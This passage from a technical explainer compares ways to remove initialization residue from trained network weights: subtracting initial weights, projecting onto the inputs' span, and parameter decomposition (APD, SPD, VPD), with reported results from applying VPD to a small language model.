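where R is the retention factor. Without decay, R is 1 and the result is simply the total change during training. This requires no data, only the initial weights (or the seed and code to recreate them), the learning rates and the decay strength.

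Subtracting the initial weights removes the residue exactly in directions where the loss has no gradient, but it can introduce errors in every other direction. Suppose the two equal inputs start with weights of 0.45 and −0.35, which add up to 0.1. Training without decay adds 0.05 to each and reaches the correct total of 0.2. Subtracting the initial weights then leaves 0.05 and 0.05. This removes the misleading difference between the weights, but it also halves the total to 0.1, because training had added only what the initial total lacked.

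The problem is worst in networks that train lazily, because they rely on random features from the initialization. Subtracting the initial weights would remove those features, so W_clean may be useful for seeing what training changed, but it isn't a working replacement for W_T.

The formula also needs the right retention factor. This factor is 1 for embeddings exempt from decay, and it doesn't apply to an L2 penalty under Adam. Even with the right factor, subtraction leaves optimizer noise and anything else Adam has added in no-gradient directions. If R is as small as the 0.006% estimated for OLMo-7B, there is almost nothing to subtract.

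### Projecting onto the layer's inputs

A safer method is the one proposed earlier for testing the effect of residue, which deletes the part of each weight vector at right angles to every input. If P is the matrix that projects onto the span of the observed inputs, the cleaned weights are

W_clean = W_T × P

Because Px = x for every observed input x, the layer's outputs on those inputs don't change. In the example, P replaces the weights 0.5 and −0.3 with 0.1 and 0.1, as weak decay would.

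Projection doesn't require the initial weights or the retention factor. Unlike subtraction, it also removes optimizer noise and Adam's by-products from the directions it deletes.

The result depends on having enough data. A sample of 300 MNIST images spans at most 300 of the 784 input directions, so using it to clean a network trained on all of MNIST would delete learned weights along with the residue. But in the deeper layers of a large model, activations probably vary at least slightly in every direction, in which case an exact projection would remove nothing.

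One could instead remove the weights' components along every direction in which the inputs barely vary. But like strong decay, this can remove weakly driven weights that matter, such as those on a pixel that is rarely bright. Projection also doesn't remove interference or memorizing weights in directions that the inputs use.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition, a more ambitious approach, splits a network's weights into components and works out which ones each input needs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). APD looks for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible used for each input. A successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), scales better and tests components by removing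 them at random.

The newest version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each term U_c V_cᵀ reads one direction, V_c, from the layer's input and writes one direction, U_c, to its output. Δ is whatever these terms don't reproduce. A second network predicts how important each term is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then weakens or removes the terms with low predicted importance, both at random and in combinations chosen to do the most damage, and penalizes any change in the model's output.

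Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 terms for its 24 weight matrices. Of these, 9,972 remained in use, and the model needed an average of only 205 at each position in a text. Goodfire, the company behind the work, describes an edit in its *Paper Summary* as evidence for the decomposition. The researchers changed a term that detects the eyes of an emoticon, and the model then predicted a shocked face every time.

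The decomposition is still incomplete. The original model had a loss of 2.71. The terms without Δ gave a loss of 2.72, but using only those with an importance above zero gave 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training computation. A longer search also found combinations of "unimportant" terms that drastically changed the output, so some of those terms must matter.

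Initialization residue has no effect on the outputs for the training data, so VPD can treat it as unimportant. But the residue may not end up in Δ, because VPD penalizes a large Δ and so favours terms that reproduce the residue along with the learned weights. A useful term could include residue in V_c without changing those outputs, and its input pattern would then look as speckled as an MNIST neuron trained without decay. Projecting V_c onto the layer's inputs would remove the speckle. The size of Δ also doesn't measure the amount of residue, because Δ can contain optimizer noise and small learned weights that the terms don't reproduce.

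Projection and parameter decomposition both run the network on data, so neither works strictly from the weights alone. The data determine which directions or components count as unused. If the sample lacks an unusual input that would trigger some behaviour, these methods may discard the weights that produce that behaviour.
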